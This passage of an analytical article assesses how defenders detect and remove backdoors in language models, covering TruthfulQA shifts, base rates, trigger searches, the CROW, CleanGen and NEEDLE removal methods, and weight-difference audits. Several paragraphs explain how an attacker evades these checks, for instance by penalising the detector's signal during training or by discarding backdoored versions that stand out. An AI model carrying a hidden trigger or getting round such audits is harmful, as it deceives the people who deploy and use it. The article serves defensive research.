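margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

With five copies, t is 2.78 and the margin is about 3s. If s is 2 points, a suspect model must be about 6 points from the average to stand out. If s is 4 points, it must be about 12 points away, and the defender would miss even the largest ToxScreen shifts. Hughes and colleagues don't report this spread, though they could estimate it by comparing the many clean controls they trained from each base model.

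Published scores are a weaker basis for comparison. If a model's download page lists a TruthfulQA score of 51 and the defender reruns the test and also gets 51, this confirms only that the builder tested the model they released. If the builder planted a backdoor, the listed score already includes its effect. Independently published scores for the base model are more useful, but only if the test settings match, because the choice of scoring method alone can change a TruthfulQA score by about 20 points.

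A defender who has only the suspect model can learn almost nothing about tampering from a TruthfulQA score of 50. The defender can still look for behaviour that is unacceptable by any standard, such as complying with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues expect that a defender would decline to deploy their leakiest refusal models for this reason, which would be a sound decision whether or not the models contained a backdoor.

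### How often would a warning be right?

Even with a reasonable comparison, most warnings could be false if backdoors are rare. In a hypothetical example, a defender screens 10,000 models, 1% of which have a backdoor. The TruthfulQA check flags 40% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

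Only 40 of the 535 flagged models, or about 7.5%, have a backdoor. Passing the check is even weaker evidence, since 60 of the 9,465 models that pass also have a backdoor. A pass therefore lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.63%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of backdoored models flagged / share of clean models flagged)

The ratio here is 0.40/0.05, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8. That is fairly strong evidence, but the starting odds are only 1 to 99. A better control would reduce the number of clean models flagged, and a reason for suspicion, such as an anonymous builder, would raise the starting odds.

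| Models with a backdoor | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 29% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 1% | 82% |

ToxScreen's refusal and steering backdoors shifted TruthfulQA scores in opposite directions, so a defender worried about both has to flag unusually high and unusually low scores. This roughly doubles the false alarms at a given threshold. A defender worried about only one behaviour could watch for shifts in one direction, if the difference in direction turns out to be real.

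### Dangerous backdoors are the ones that pass

In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues raise a problem that better statistics can't fix. A model visibly damaged by a backdoor fails ordinary checks, so nobody deploys it. The backdoors worth defending against are therefore those that preserve the model's abilities and reasonable behaviour. Hughes and colleagues add that simple backdoor training, including their own, often damages models too much for production use.

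The 40% in the example is therefore probably too high for backdoors that reach users. Suppose ordinary checks have already removed the worst cases, and the TruthfulQA test flags only 10% of the backdoored models that remain. If 1% of models are backdoored and the test flags 5% of clean models, only about 2% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If the test flags backdoored and clean models equally often, a flagged model is no more likely to have a backdoor than an unflagged one.

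An attacker may not know which tests the defender will run. In ToxScreen, an attacker who had checked only the three benchmarks whose scores hardly changed would have missed the change on TruthfulQA. A defender can exploit this by keeping some tests private.

A private test has no published scores, so the defender must also run it on clean models to learn what is normal. The attacker doesn't need to know the questions if the backdoored model's ordinary answers stay close to those of a clean fine-tune on a wide range of prompts. A malicious builder can train a matched clean model, which the defender lacks, compare the two models on dozens of benchmarks, and discard any backdoored version that stands out. The undetectability theorems show that a builder who writes the trigger check directly into the model can leave no difference that any benchmark could detect.

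Checking for lost quality works better against an attacker who can only poison data. Someone who plants text on the web doesn't see the finished model and can't retrain it if its TruthfulQA score shifts. They can test the poisoned text on a smaller open model, but the side effects may differ in the target model.

### Jailbreaks as a warning sign

Hughes and colleagues suggest that being unusually easy to *jailbreak* (to talk out of safety training) is a second sign that a model has been tampered with. In some of their models, many strings other than the planted trigger switched off refusals.

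Unlike TruthfulQA, this check can find the trigger. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the tokens in their search by success rate, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. But the search tests about 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each, so it needs about 3.6 million replies per model, compared with 817 for TruthfulQA. It also works worst on the models that look most suspicious, because other successful tokens outrank the trigger. For Qwen3-4B's refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th.

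As with TruthfulQA, the defender needs to know how clean models normally behave, since they also comply with some harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues ran the search on clean controls and report that, for the misclassification backdoors, the controls showed no outlier comparable to the trigger. They don't say how often a clean fine-tuned model would look broadly jailbreakable, so this sign has no known false-alarm rate either.

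They also tried to distinguish triggers from ordinary jailbreaks without using a clean model. For each candidate token, they measured how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends on the weights that produce it, and divided this by the same measurement without the token. Planted triggers weakened this dependence much more than jailbreak strings did. In the post's experiments, combining this ratio with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while a standard method for optimising jailbreak prompts never did. Because the method compares the suspect model only with itself, it fits the paper's assumptions better than a TruthfulQA shift does.

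### Does removal leave a telltale loss?

A defender might also try to remove a possible backdoor and check how much the model's abilities decline. If the backdoor shares weights with ordinary skills, removing it could damage them, so an unusually large loss might indicate that the model had a backdoor. Das and colleagues measured this loss with two removal methods.

The first, CROW, comes from Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*. It rests on the observation that a trigger causes abrupt changes in a model's internal state between one layer and the next. The method fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples and penalises such changes:

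loss = ordinary training loss + α × average of (1 − cosine similarity between neighbouring layers)

The training program computes the penalty on slightly perturbed inputs, which stand in for the unknown trigger. The constant α sets the penalty's weight.

The second method, CleanGen, does not change the model's weights. It uses a trusted model to check each token as the suspect model generates it, and replaces any token to which the suspect model assigns a suspiciously high probability.

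The table shows average MMLU scores for Llama-2-7b-chat, calculated from the 48 individual scores for each attack. The model scored 0.46 before any attack.

| Attack | Backdoored | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

(Das and colleagues print averages of about 0.24 for SFT and DPO after CleanGen, but these must be errors, because none of the individual scores is below 0.44.)

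The larger Llama-2-13b-chat behaved similarly. It scored 0.52 before any attack, 0.42 to 0.44 on average after CROW, and 0.50 to 0.51 after CleanGen.

Das and colleagues suggest that CROW's losses arise because backdoor training changes weights that also matter for general ability. Testing this requires applying CROW to a clean Llama, which they don't report doing. Their 0.46 baseline is the clean model without CROW. Min and colleagues did apply CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B, but they measured its resistance to jailbreaks, not its general performance.

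The results suggest that much of the loss comes from CROW itself. The backdoors meant to make the model more positive barely worked, so CROW had little to remove. Yet in all five attacks, MMLU after CROW was within about a point of its score for the negative backdoors. In other cases, MMLU fell even though the backdoor survived. In one VPI model that criticises Joe Biden, CROW raised the negativity score from 0.45 to 0.67 while MMLU fell from 0.46 to 0.28.

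Min and colleagues' own tests also support this. With α at 5.5, a backdoor in CodeLlama-7B succeeded only 0.87% of the time, and the model scored 3.95 on MT-Bench. Raising α to 11 lowered the score to 3.23, although the backdoor already almost never worked at 5.5.

CBA models lost about 4 points under CROW, while SFT and DPO models lost 11 or 12. This difference between attacks needs another explanation. Some kinds of fine-tuning may leave a model more fragile. Whether the backdoor contributes is unclear without a comparison with backdoor-free SFT and DPO models also treated with CROW.

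CleanGen's good results don't show that removing the backdoors was harmless, because its trusted model was the original clean Llama, which scores 0.46. Replacing tokens with the clean model's choices moves the score back towards 0.46. A defender who has the clean model could use it instead of the suspect model.

In newer comparisons, the loss also depends heavily on the method. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) tested several methods on the same six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. Losses are relative to the backdoored model's own benchmark scores.

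| Method | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: ability lost | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | 65.4% | −2.0% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 4.5% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

(A negative loss is a gain.)

NEEDLE, their own method, compares the model's internal activity with and without a known trigger, finds the direction in which the two differ, and edits the weights so that they no longer add anything in that direction. It removed more of the backdoor than CROW did in both models and reduced quality much less, so removing these backdoors from Gemma doesn't require a 14.8% loss.

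Removing a backdoor can also cause damage that ability benchmarks miss. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma model, deleting only the backdoor direction reduced ability by just 0.3%, but harmful replies rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit reduced that rise to about 6 points.

Two other studies also removed backdoors with little loss of quality. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that average attack success fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while the average utility score went from 3.57 to 3.56. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes planting a second, known backdoor and then training it away, which also weakened the unknown one. MT-Bench scores did not fall substantially across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. A small loss of quality after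 removal therefore doesn't mean that the model was clean.

Cao and colleagues did include a clean model as a control when they tested a cruder defence on diffusion models. They randomly dropped tokens from the prompts to disrupt the trigger. When they dropped 10% or more, the share of good answers fell from 85% to below 70% for the clean model and from about 82% to below 60% for the backdoored one. A defender who saw only the backdoored model's result could easily blame the backdoor for the whole drop, even though the clean model also lost at least 15 points.

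### Reading the weights instead

The capital-city model's clean accuracy is about 0.88 with or without the backdoor, so that score can't reveal it. But Khilar found part of the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model.

The method subtracts each weight matrix of a reference model, a clean fine-tune of the same base model, from the matching matrix of the suspect model, giving ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference). For each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies ΔW by the internal representation *x* that the layer would receive for that token and measures the size of the result. If training made "ledger" a trigger, the result should be unusually large for "ledger".

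These raw sizes are almost useless by themselves, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model largely agree on which tokens score highest (a correlation of 0.78). So Khilar measures the differences between clean fine-tunes too, and converts each token's raw size into a standard score:

z = (size for the suspect − average size between clean models) / standard deviation between clean models

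For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, "ledger" scored highest out of 49,152 tokens (words or word fragments). Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

This method also requires the auditor to have the base model, at least five clean fine-tunes of it, and another to serve as the reference. That is more than the ToxScreen defender has, but about what a defender would need to calibrate a TruthfulQA check. The weights yield a specific word that the auditor can test by putting it in front of questions and seeing whether the answers change, while a shifted TruthfulQA score gives no hint of what to test.

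Khilar's method has the same base-rate problem when used as a yes-or-no detector. An early version flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different learning rate. After a correction, it flagged none of six, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. If 1% of models have backdoors, even a detector that catches all of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 1% for half its warnings to be right.

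An attacker who knows how the method works can also defeat it. When Khilar added the detector's measurement to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer returned a trigger token for either of the two backdoors tested. Attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. The main tests covered only one synthetic task and models with at most 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

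A quality check is best used to choose which models to examine with methods like these. In the invented example, a defender who ran a resource-intensive trigger search on only the 535 flagged models would do about 5% of the work of searching all 10,000, and could find up to 40 of the 100 backdoors. A TruthfulQA score takes little effort to get, and an odd one is a reason to look further, but a normal score doesn't justify trusting a model that the defender already had grounds to suspect.
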